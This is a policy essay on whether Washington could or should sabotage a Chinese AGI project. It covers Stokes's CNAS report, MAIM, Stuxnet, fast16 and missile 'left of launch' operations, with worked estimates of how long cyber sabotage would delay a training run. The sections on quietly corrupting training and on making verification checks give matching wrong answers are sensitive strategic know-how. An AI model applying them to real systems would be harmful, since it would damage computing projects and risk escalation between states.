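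## The argument for preparing sabotage as a last resort

The debate over MAIM is about whether a threat would deter a rival. A government could also prepare to sabotage a Chinese project without threatening anyone, and decide in an emergency whether to go ahead. The closest published proposal to this is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS released on 27 August 2026. He wants Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and none of his nine recommendations is to make a public threat.

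Sabotage as a last resort is brute force in Schelling's terms, so preparing for it is simpler than MAIM. Chinese leaders do not have to believe a threat or agree on a red line, and the United States does not have to leave its own data centres open to attack. But secret preparations do not deter anyone, so they would be useful only if the operation itself worked.

### Four phases of AGI's arrival

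Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict when or whether it will arrive. He considers the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it.

The purpose of sabotage would change from one phase to the next. In the first, which resembles the present, American operators would mostly slow competitors who are already behind. Sabotage could achieve the most in the second phase, because China would not yet have the system. In the third, it could only interrupt a system that China was already using, although there would then be something worth stealing. Once both countries had AGI, each could use it to defend its own networks and attack the other's. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together, so officials could easily prepare for the second phase and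 end up in the third.

Although American developers are months ahead, Stokes thinks a Chinese laboratory could make a "surprise technological breakthrough". He points to China's progress in robotics and other "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine.

Other parts of his analysis make an emergency seem less likely. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. He also describes five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political effects. All five could work in complicated ways, and a country might fail to turn its AGI into power at all. If so, a country that came second might have time to catch up, and a president who attacked in the second phase would risk war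 to avoid a loss that might never happen.

### What a country that is behind could do

Stokes wants the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber attacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first.

He supports diplomatic channels with Beijing but expects little from them soon. At an online event on 3 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, he said the best outcome would be for both sides to find their talks constructive.

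Theft would leave the Chinese project running, so it would give Beijing less reason to retaliate than sabotage would. Stokes argues that China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify it "legally and normatively". He acknowledges a practical difficulty, which is that US intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets for decades. Stealing a copy would also help little if the main worry was that nobody could control the system, because it would add a second uncontrolled system.

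The next option is sabotage, through physical infiltration or a cyber attack. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyber attacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's Adviser"), from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reason is that states already accept cyber attacks, to some extent, as a normal practice below the threshold of war.

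This is plausible for the cyber operations that states usually carry out against each other. China and the United States have tolerated a great deal of spying and intrusions into networks that matter in wartime without going to war. However, neither is known to have wrecked a project that the other's leaders considered decisive for their future. An American president would be most tempted to sabotage a Chinese laboratory if AGI seemed likely to settle the contest between the two countries, which is also when Chinese leaders would have the most to lose. Past tolerance is therefore least reliable as a guide in the situation Stokes wants to prepare for.

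Stokes's last option is military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has achieved AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to escalation. He notes that conventional weapons could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. US agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and with which weapons, while considering the risk of a general war.

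### Cyber sabotage compared with strikes

Most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own country's borders, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks", according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Missiles would have to get past air defences, and attacking the homeland of a nuclear power would be a serious escalation. The Amazon data centres that Iran struck in the Gulf in March 2026 were not in a nuclear power's homeland.

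| | Cyber sabotage | Missile or air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Likely damage | Lost time and spoiled work, with damage to equipment in some cases | Destroyed chips and buildings, which export controls would make harder to replace |
| What would probably survive | The chips, backups and staff | Copies of the code and weights held elsewhere, and other data centres |
| Preparation | Finding weaknesses and often gaining access to Chinese networks well in advance | Choosing targets and moving forces, mostly outside China |
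| Chance of hiding the US role | Fair at first, but investigators might uncover it later | Almost none |
| Predictability | Low, because the defender may change the system or close off access | Higher against a known building, if the weapons get through |
| Control over escalation | Operators may be able to begin with something small | Even one strike would be an attack on Chinese territory |

A cyber attack is clearly less dangerous than a bombing raid, but its effects are harder to predict. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that cyber attacks have imposed significant costs but have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine. Stopping one company's training run is a far smaller task and might succeed, but this record suggests that a president should be cautious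 about promises of a decisive result, particularly if the next option after a failed cyber attack is a bombing raid.

### How a planning exercise became a call to bomb

Several press accounts presented Stokes's options as his advice. A TechRadar headline said he was telling the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. TechRadar also wrote that the country "should" try sabotage, but the passage Wilkins quotes describes what a "laggard state" could do. Stokes's remark that cyber attacks "might not" bring large-scale retaliation became a statement that they wouldn't.

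Wilkins opens with the idea of bombing the data centres "to smithereens" and says that Stokes wants "readiness drills", which sounds like soldiers rehearsing an attack. A scenario exercise is normally a discussion in which officials respond to an invented crisis. Wilkins and TechRadar also say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he explicitly declines to judge whether it will emerge. The claim about strikes then spread to the OECD's AI incident database, in the entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Software wrote the entry, and the page carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

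Still, the journalists had grounds for mentioning strikes. The executive summary refers only to how the United States might "intervene", but Stokes includes preventive strikes among the measures that Washington should consider. At the event in September he said that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. That is more than an academic exercise, but far short of recommending an attack.

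The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the idea before Stokes, writing in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue" data centre by airstrike. But Yudkowsky wanted to enforce a worldwide ban that would also bind the United States, while Stokes is concerned with China getting AGI first.

### What an exercise could teach

RAND has been running similar exercises, called Day After AGI. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and have to recommend a US response to some development in advanced AI. Each scenario combines an immediate crisis with a sign of where AI may be heading. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Others in the series are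 Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

An exercise on Stokes's question would have to begin earlier than the day after AGI. The players might receive uncertain reports about a Chinese laboratory and have to decide whether to wait, warn Beijing or act. They would probably soon discover gaps in US preparations. For example, nobody might know how much computing power the laboratory had, or the CIA and Cyber Command might each expect the other to be in charge. Stokes also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and an exercise could show which of these measurements a president would want.

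A wargame cannot show whether a cyber attack would work, because the organisers decide the outcome based partly on what they already believe about Chinese defences. An American playing Xi Jinping also cannot show how Xi would respond. The results depend on who plays, since people who think the first country to reach AGI will win everything are likely to favour harsher measures than people who expect the second country to catch up. Rich Girven of RAND describes the field as "still largely speculative" and presents the exercises as a source of structured feedback. The exercises are better evidence of how Americans reason under pressure than of how China or its computer systems would respond.

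### When states have attacked a rival's programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats fear for survival as a reason to attack, and there is historical support for this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's AGI initiative, notes that great powers facing a threatening shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars. Many others in that position have not, and nuclear programmes offer some evidence about when states refrain from attacking.

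Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In all three cases the attacker had long regarded the target as an enemy and could identify a few important sites, and the target had no nuclear weapons. Only the hostility applies to China, which has a nuclear arsenal, at least seven developers of advanced AI and many data centres. Even that hostility exists alongside extensive trade and an official dialogue on AI.

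North Korea is a partial exception. The United States reportedly carried out cyber operations against its weapons programmes after its first nuclear test in 2006, but it did not bomb them. This fits Stokes's view that leaders consider cyber attacks less likely to start a war. However, North Korea is much weaker than China and had fewer ways to retaliate against the United States.

The United States has also considered a preventive attack on China itself. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear programme, but Moscow was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American officials had studied military options and still chose to accept a Chinese bomb, so planning for an attack does not necessarily lead to one. But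 the case for restraint is stronger now than in 1964, because China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### The objections

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that strikes would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres because of how someone might use them in the future. This is the usual objection to preventive war, and it is especially strong for AI, since the same data centre could be used to design medicines or weapons. His warning about strikes applies less directly to cyber sabotage, but it would apply fully if China answered a cyber attack with force.

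TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Stokes's discussion of a "laggard state" could describe either country, and China is currently behind. American officials who prepared sabotage as a last resort would therefore be developing a justification that Chinese officials could use first.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a simple model to show how the United States and China could both end up worse off. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that commits sabotage alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. The United States does better by attacking whatever China does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather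 than 0 if China attacks. China is in the same position, so both attack and get 1 each instead of 3. In Root's model, likewise, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

Repeating the game can give both countries a reason for restraint. If each would respond to one act of sabotage by attacking in every later round, restraint is worthwhile as long as both value the next round at least a third as much as the present one, since (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. But leaders who thought AGI would end the contest would see no later rounds worth protecting. A plan reserved for that moment would be used when the usual reason for restraint no longer applied.

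In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that a race becomes dangerous when governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose addressing this fear by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Their aim is to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. The United States could do this and still prepare to sabotage China, but China could take the same measures, which would make sabotage harder.

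### Why planning can look like a threat

Governments routinely plan for wars they do not want, and their rivals expect it. The US can draw up a plan to bomb a data centre and do nothing more until a president asks for it. Cyber sabotage is harder to prepare through planning alone, because operators may have to get into the target's systems long beforehand.

If Chinese engineers found American tools in a laboratory's network, they could not tell whether the president had ordered an attack or only wanted the option. Their government would have to assume an attack had been ordered, at least until the engineers had removed the tools. It might also be more inclined to suspect sabotage the next time a training run failed for ordinary reasons. A public think-tank report can have a similar but milder effect. The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers* has already suggested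 that Stokes's more extreme ideas could become official US policy.

Washington could reduce this risk by first holding the exercise and improving its intelligence, and leaving any intrusion meant for sabotage to a separate decision by the president. The exercise alone would cost little and be much less provocative than an intrusion. But if a warning came late, the cyber option might not be ready, and the president would then have to choose between letting the Chinese project continue and bombing it.

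## Would cyber sabotage stop an AI programme or only delay it?

A cyberattack would be useful in an emergency only if it could do enough damage to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotaging a large AI project would be relatively easy, while their critics expect sabotage to do little more than delay the rival. No government has admitted attacking a training run, so the best evidence comes from sabotage of nuclear and missile programmes.

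### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel built to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet made the centrifuges' motors run too fast for 15 minutes, then slowed them down about four weeks later. Both times, it switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, a Dutch agent secretly installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007. It went undetected for about three years.

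Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or about 12% of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak in November 2009. Accounts that put the loss at a fifth must be using a smaller total, perhaps only the machines that were running. The worst damage was in a section with 18 groups of centrifuges. Twelve groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six in November. By February 2010 the operators had disconnected 11 groups, and six were still idle that August.

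Yet the plant's total output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage was at its worst, and stayed at the higher level for months. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year even without sabotage, according to officials close to the IAEA, and Iran had designed the plant so that staff could replace them quickly. Output was still far below what the machines should have achieved, and after February Iran had to feed in more uranium gas for each kilogram of product. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium nevertheless grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

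Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the breakages. They could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of motor controller that the malware looked for. Bad manufacturing was another possible cause, although it did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, did admit in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

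### Why estimates of the delay differ

Estimates of how far Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme range from five years or more to no time at all. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, said the delay might have been five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. The textbook chapter *Strategic Cyber Effects* reports that Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, thought it was two to three years. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and found no setback in the inspectors' figures.

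Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Barzashka compared the plant's performance with earlier years and found that it had improved, though she accepted that it might have improved faster without the attack. Hayden and Kaspersky estimated how much progress Iran would have made without the attack, which nobody can observe. A report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in early 2011 concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 but not the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka's negative verdict applies specifically to the 2009 version of the malware, so it is weaker evidence about any effect an earlier version had from 2007 onwards.

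The political scientist Jon Lindsay took a position between these extremes. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, he wrote that Stuxnet "at best" produced a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment. He explained why in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, who thought cyber weapons were revolutionary. The attackers had to stay hidden to achieve anything, so they reduced the plant's efficiency and avoided a catastrophic breakdown that would have exposed them. They were this careful even though Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords still in place and some publicly known weaknesses unfixed. After researchers discovered Stuxnet, security experts around the world gave Iran free analysis and repairs.

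According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's developers wanted to slow enrichment gradually and buy time to get Iran back into negotiations. They may never have intended to destroy the plant. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in November 2013, but it is difficult to give Stuxnet much credit for that, because by then Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions and its stockpile was nearly ten times as large as in 2008.

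Barzashka went further and argued that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. It made Iranian officials protect their nuclear sites more carefully, which would make later cyber attacks harder. Other governments also believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, so Iran could make progress with less attention. American officials could make the same mistake about a rival's AI programme, whose internal progress is even harder to measure than the number of centrifuges in a hall.

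Based on the inspectors' records, Stuxnet probably destroyed many machines and disrupted one section of the plant for most of a year, without stopping the programme's growth. The long estimates of delay could still be right, but these records point to a much smaller effect.

### Making engineers doubt their own work

Sabotage can also slow a project by misleading the people who run it. At Natanz, Iranian officials did not know why so many centrifuges were failing. They shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists, according to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025). One participant in the operation said it was meant to make the Iranians feel stupid.

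Vićić and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how hidden sabotage could persuade a government to give up a project. The sabotage makes the project look less likely to succeed, so the government becomes less willing to endure sanctions for it. This works much less well once the government suspects sabotage. In an invented example, suppose leaders think a design has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound design passes a test 80% of the time, and a bad one always fails. After one failed test, leaders who do not suspect sabotage should lower their estimate to about 17%. If they thought before the test that there was an even chance someone had rigged it to fail, they should lower their estimate only to about 38%. If they were sure someone had rigged it, they learn nothing from the failure and should stay at 50%.

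Vićić and colleagues find that, in the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from sabotage but has to continue it, because stopping would embolden the target further. This is awkward for MAIM, because the more clearly Washington said it was ready to sabotage Chinese projects, the less it could rely on Chinese engineers blaming themselves for failures.

A second case of deception came to light in April 2026, when SentinelOne's *fast16* described malware from 2005 that quietly altered the results of engineering calculations. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted simulations of nuclear explosions. It replaced some results with slightly lower ones, so that engineers would think a workable design had failed. It could handle up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that its developers tracked which versions their targets used over several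 years.

The malware's probable target was Iran, although the physicist David Albright told Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The malware's name appears in a leaked NSA tool, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it, but nobody has proved who did. Albright thinks it "could have been very disruptive", but there is no public evidence of how much delay it caused.

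Even so, fast16 is the closest known precedent for corrupting an AI training run, because it attacked computing work directly. SentinelOne points out that the engineers could have exposed it by repeating a calculation on a separate system. The malware's developers anticipated this and made it spread to other computers on the same network, which would then give the same wrong answers. The check would have worked only on an uninfected machine.

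### North Korea's missiles

The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. The attacks were meant to make test launches fail in their opening seconds, an approach that American officials call "left of launch". They seemed to work at first, as seven of North Korea's eight Musudan missile tests in 2016 failed.

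But new missiles often fail, and North Korea had not flown the Musudan before 2016. Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the failures would have happened anyway. From a distance, a bad weld or a design fault can look much like sabotage. Other North Korean missiles were also flying well in the same period. The US government has not published evidence that it caused any particular failure.

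In 2017 North Korea successfully tested two types of missile with intercontinental range. Even if American operators did hold back the Musudan, North Korea reached a more ambitious goal with other designs. A Chinese laboratory that kept failing with one approach to training might likewise switch to another, or a competitor might succeed with it.

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme but failed because it could not reach the key computers. Natanz may therefore make sabotage look more effective than it is, since successful operations are more likely to leave broken machines and become famous.

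### How an AI project compares with Natanz

An AI developer can restore its code and weights from a copy, whereas Iran had to build another centrifuge each time one broke. Damaged chips do have to be replaced, and that is harder for China than replacing simple centrifuges was for Iran.

Failure is normal in both settings. Meta reported in 2024 that one training run for its Llama 3 model suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware, and that the chips still spent over 90% of the time on useful work. Engineers would therefore not be suspicious if a saboteur caused one more interruption, but they are also well practised at restarting.

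In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) concludes from the costs and benefits of Stuxnet that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. An AI project's files are therefore probably easier to damage than its power equipment or chips, but they are also much easier to restore.

| Kind of damage | What the project loses | What shortens recovery | What lengthens it |
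|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power or computing | Time on the chips, and perhaps some of the equipment | Spare chips, a second site, replacement parts in stock | Physical damage to parts that are slow to make or subject to export controls |
| Loss of code or weights | Work done since the last backup | Copies kept off the main network | Backups that the attacker can also reach |
| Hidden corruption of training | Everything the corruption has affected, plus the time to find its cause | Early detection, older clean copies, checks on separate machines | Gradual errors that look like ordinary research problems |
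| Compromised suppliers | Confidence in equipment or software already in use | Other suppliers, and good records of what is installed where | The same faulty part in many data centres |

Staff knowledge affects all four. Engineers who built a system can usually tell which results look wrong and which parts to check first. A laboratory that dismissed people it suspected of incompetence, as Iran did, would slow its own recovery, and the dismissals might help the attackers more than the original damage did.

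Attacks through suppliers predate Stuxnet. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran bought some of its motor controllers through smuggling networks, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with a batch from Turkey. The damage was limited, and Iran changed suppliers several times. Albright and colleagues thought that years of open and secret interference with Iran's purchases abroad had slowed the centrifuge programme significantly while doing little harm to anyone else. This supports export controls as well as sabotage. China's AI companies have also obtained restricted chips through indirect routes, which could give an attacker an opening, and a company that discovered tampering would have to find replacements in a restricted market.

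Sabotage through a supplier that serves many customers could also cause damage well beyond the intended target. Stuxnet had to travel between computers to reach the Natanz plant, and researchers discovered it because it spread far outside the plant. American and Chinese AI developers use some of the same software and hardware, so similar spread could damage the American projects that the sabotage was meant to protect.

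### How long a delay might last

An attack delays a developer by roughly the time it takes to repeat any lost work plus the time it takes to find and repair the problem. Suppose a laboratory saves a copy of its model every hour and a cyber attack shuts down its data centre for 10 days. The laboratory loses at most 10 days and one hour of training time. The project might lose less, because its researchers could spend the 10 days on other work, such as preparing data or analysing earlier results.

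Now suppose that the data centre keeps running but an attacker has corrupted the training, and nobody notices for 45 days. All the hourly copies from those 45 days are suspect, so the laboratory must find out what went wrong, return to the last clean copy and repeat the work. If the investigation takes 15 days and training stops meanwhile, the total delay is 60 days. Frequent backups are almost no help here unless the laboratory also keeps old ones.

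| Case | Work to repeat | Search and repair | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, with hourly backups | Up to 1 hour | 10 days | About 10 days |
| Corruption unnoticed for 45 days, with an older clean copy | 45 days | 15 days | 60 days |
| The same corruption, discovered on day 70 of training, with copies kept for only 30 days | 70 days | 15 days | 85 days |

In the last case, the corruption began on day 25 but the oldest surviving copy is from day 40, so the laboratory has to start from the beginning. The figures are invented, and a real laboratory might be able to repair a damaged model without repeating everything. It might also never find the cause and have to decide whether to trust the model. That uncertainty could be the most serious effect for a government that wanted to use the model in weapons or intelligence work.

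These delays are small compared with the present gap between the two countries. Chinese developers are probably six to nine months behind, so a 10-day shutdown would widen the gap by about 4% to 6%, which would hardly be worth the risk of a confrontation with a nuclear power. A 60-day delay would widen it by between a fifth and a third. Sabotage would be worth more in the unlikely situation that worries Stokes, where a Chinese laboratory is slightly ahead. If that laboratory led by a month, a 60-day delay could put its American competitors ahead.

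Sabotaging one company may delay China by less than it delays that company. Suppose the leading Chinese developer is two months ahead of the next one, and sabotage sets it back by six months. China then reaches the same capability only two months later than it would have, because the second company gets there first. The delay could be shorter still if the companies shared their methods or the government moved chips from one to another. To delay China for long, an attacker would have to hit several developers at about the same time or damage something they all depended on.

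Delaying even one laboratory by a year would take six successful operations that each set it back 60 days. If each had a 70% chance of working, the chance that all six did would be about 12%. The true odds might well be worse, since the laboratory would learn from each attack and close off the access it had used. According to the abstract of his 2013 study of Stuxnet, Lindsay found that cyber capabilities can "marginally enhance the power of stronger over weaker actors". China is far stronger than Iran, Stuxnet's target, and can afford to rebuild.

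Permanent damage to chips is the main exception to this pattern of short delays. Barnett and Scher leave open how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data centre. China could well need years to make the best chips, but much less time to put up the buildings. Destroying a large share of a laboratory's chips might therefore set it back further than any attack on its files, unless Washington then licensed the sale of replacements. But ruining thousands of chips through computer networks alone would be difficult, and the attack would be hard to pass off as an accident.

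A short delay could still be useful if the United States had a plan for the time it gained. Lindsay similarly thinks that surprise attacks help a state to win only if it follows them up with physical force while the advantage lasts. For AI, the follow-up could be peaceful, such as an urgent negotiation or better protection for American networks. Without a follow-up, the attacker would have used up access to the laboratory that may have taken years to establish, and gained only a few weeks.

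### AI-assisted attack

The preparation required is one of the main limits on cyber sabotage. Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report, that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. He suggests this helps explain why cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. Lindsay notes that the George W. Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the cost of existing agencies and expertise.

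AI could reduce this work considerably. In September 2025 Withers thought AI systems were only beginning to be able to carry out complex cyber operations on their own. By July 2026 the strongest American models were completing most of the simulated attack on a corporate network that British and American testing bodies use. If similar tools worked against real laboratories, a president who received a late warning might not have to wait months for a cyber option.

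That is far from certain, because the tests leave out much of what makes sabotage difficult. The UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its simulated networks lack active defenders and do not penalise models for setting off alarms. Simulations also have a known route to the end, whereas there may be no such route into a well-run laboratory. After breaking in, someone who wanted to corrupt a training run for 45 days would have to stay hidden throughout and understand the project well enough to do harm that its engineers would overlook.

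AI cannot easily supply that understanding if the necessary facts are inside the target. Stuxnet's developers apparently knew things about the equipment at Natanz that even the IAEA's inspectors did not. Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise behind fast16 "massive". An AI system might replace some of the programmers and analysts on such a project, but the project would still need spies or earlier intrusions to learn how a particular Chinese laboratory trains its models.

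Withers's reasons for thinking that AI may come to help attackers more than defenders apply unevenly to AI laboratories. The most capable systems are expensive to run, so an attacker can concentrate them on one weak point while a defender must protect a whole network. This is a serious problem for a hospital, but less so for an AI developer, which has an enormous supply of chips and relatively few critical systems. Withers also expects that AI could eventually carry out entire attacks at machine speed. This could be an advantage in a crisis, but it would leave officials less time to call off an operation that was going wrong.

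His last reason is that AI systems remain unreliable, which hurts defenders more because attackers can often tolerate mistakes. The United States would be less tolerant of mistakes than a criminal gang might be, since its software could shut down a Chinese hospital or power grid while looking for a laboratory. A president who wanted to keep sabotage below the level of war would have to supervise an AI attacker closely, and would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

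### Why AI helps defenders too

AI can help defenders analyse malware, as the history of fast16 shows. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017, and almost no security software recognised it as hostile. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019 and spent years trying to work out what it did. He and a colleague eventually used AI to help them identify its purpose, which was to corrupt precise calculations. In July 2026 SentinelOne announced that it had turned the investigation into a test of whether AI models could do the whole analysis unaided.

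A laboratory could use AI in the same way to search its own systems for tampering. If this uncovered the corruption after 10 days instead of 45, the total delay in the example above would fall from 60 days to 25, and the attacker would have less time to reach the backups.

Much less public evidence exists about the security of AI data centres themselves, particularly Chinese ones. Barnett and Scher think frontier projects are probably easy to see and sabotage at present, because training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. An American official told The Record that it is difficult to get deep into Chinese systems. Both can be true if many data centres have weaknesses but an attacker needs lasting access to cause more than a brief disruption.

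Since Chinese models did worse than American ones in the July tests, American attackers might have better AI tools than Chinese defenders for some time. But defenders have information that attackers lack, such as the original code and a record of how training normally runs, and a somewhat weaker model may be good enough to compare the current code and training against them.

Checking for sabotage also slows an AI programme, even if no attack ever comes. If a laboratory set aside 10% of its chips to repeat calculations on separate machines, a training run that would have taken 180 days would take 200. That 20-day delay would be twice as long as the one caused by the 10-day shutdown.

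## Could Washington tell when to act?

A delay of a few weeks or months would matter most just before a rival's breakthrough, so American officials would have to recognise that moment from outside. Threatening sabotage requires the same knowledge, because Chinese leaders will take a warning seriously only if they expect Washington to notice when they ignore it. They also have to understand what the warning forbids before they can obey it.

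Nuclear tests leave physical evidence. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some senior American officials still did not accept the finding until they saw further intelligence. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders could observe, and that a bystander usually cannot see that someone is using AI.

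### What outsiders can see

Advanced AI needs a lot of conspicuous equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The main sign is the cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller data centres.

Epoch AI used public sources, concentrating on the largest sites, to locate the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, and another 1.12 million only as far as China. Intelligence agencies with spies and secret imagery should do better, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be less than 1% of those 1.12 million.

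According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and could then spread one training run across several clusters. Hiding a very large project in one place is harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could conceivably train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. But the hardware would need constant hands-on maintenance during training, so an undersea site would make sense only for a state that cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. Mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain.

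All these signs concern a country's capacity to train models and show little about how well its researchers use it. A better algorithm may be a short piece of code that a dozen people know about, and developers can use a model to do research for them without ever releasing it.

### Arnold's argument

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies on each government observing the other's progress, and that both are likely to fail at it. He thinks agencies will watch chips, data centres and computing power because they can count them, but progress may instead come from new algorithms, new architectures or ways of learning more from less data. Analysts would have to follow all of these, as well as talent and energy, and still guess which mattered most.

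Rapid progress makes it even harder to tell when to act. Arnold expects progress in spurts, and in the extreme case a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days would be over before a spy's report reached the president. This objection is much weaker if a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

AI development is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and several Chinese companies have more than one site. He thinks American spies have the harder task, because leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on surveillance at home. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not yet exist and may arrive after a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

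Arnold's last concern is that spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent who can see how far a laboratory has got can often steal its work as well, so each government has reason to treat the other's monitoring as an attempt to get ahead. China would also have a motive to spread false information understating its progress, since a laboratory that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion.

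Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, that the race itself and not MAIM makes poor visibility dangerous, gives an American president no better information.

### The surprise of January 2025

Arnold tests his argument on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms, according to its developers. The model shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that Arnold quotes, inferred that US intelligence agencies had not warned the officials of what DeepSeek had achieved.

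The episode supports Arnold's point about counting chips, since an analyst who relied on that method would have underestimated DeepSeek. But the company had hardly been secretive. It previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published the model on which it built R1, along with a technical report. Outsiders mostly failed to appreciate this public evidence. Officials may even have received a warning and ignored it, as some did at first in 1949. A laboratory that was trying to hide its work would be harder to assess than DeepSeek was.

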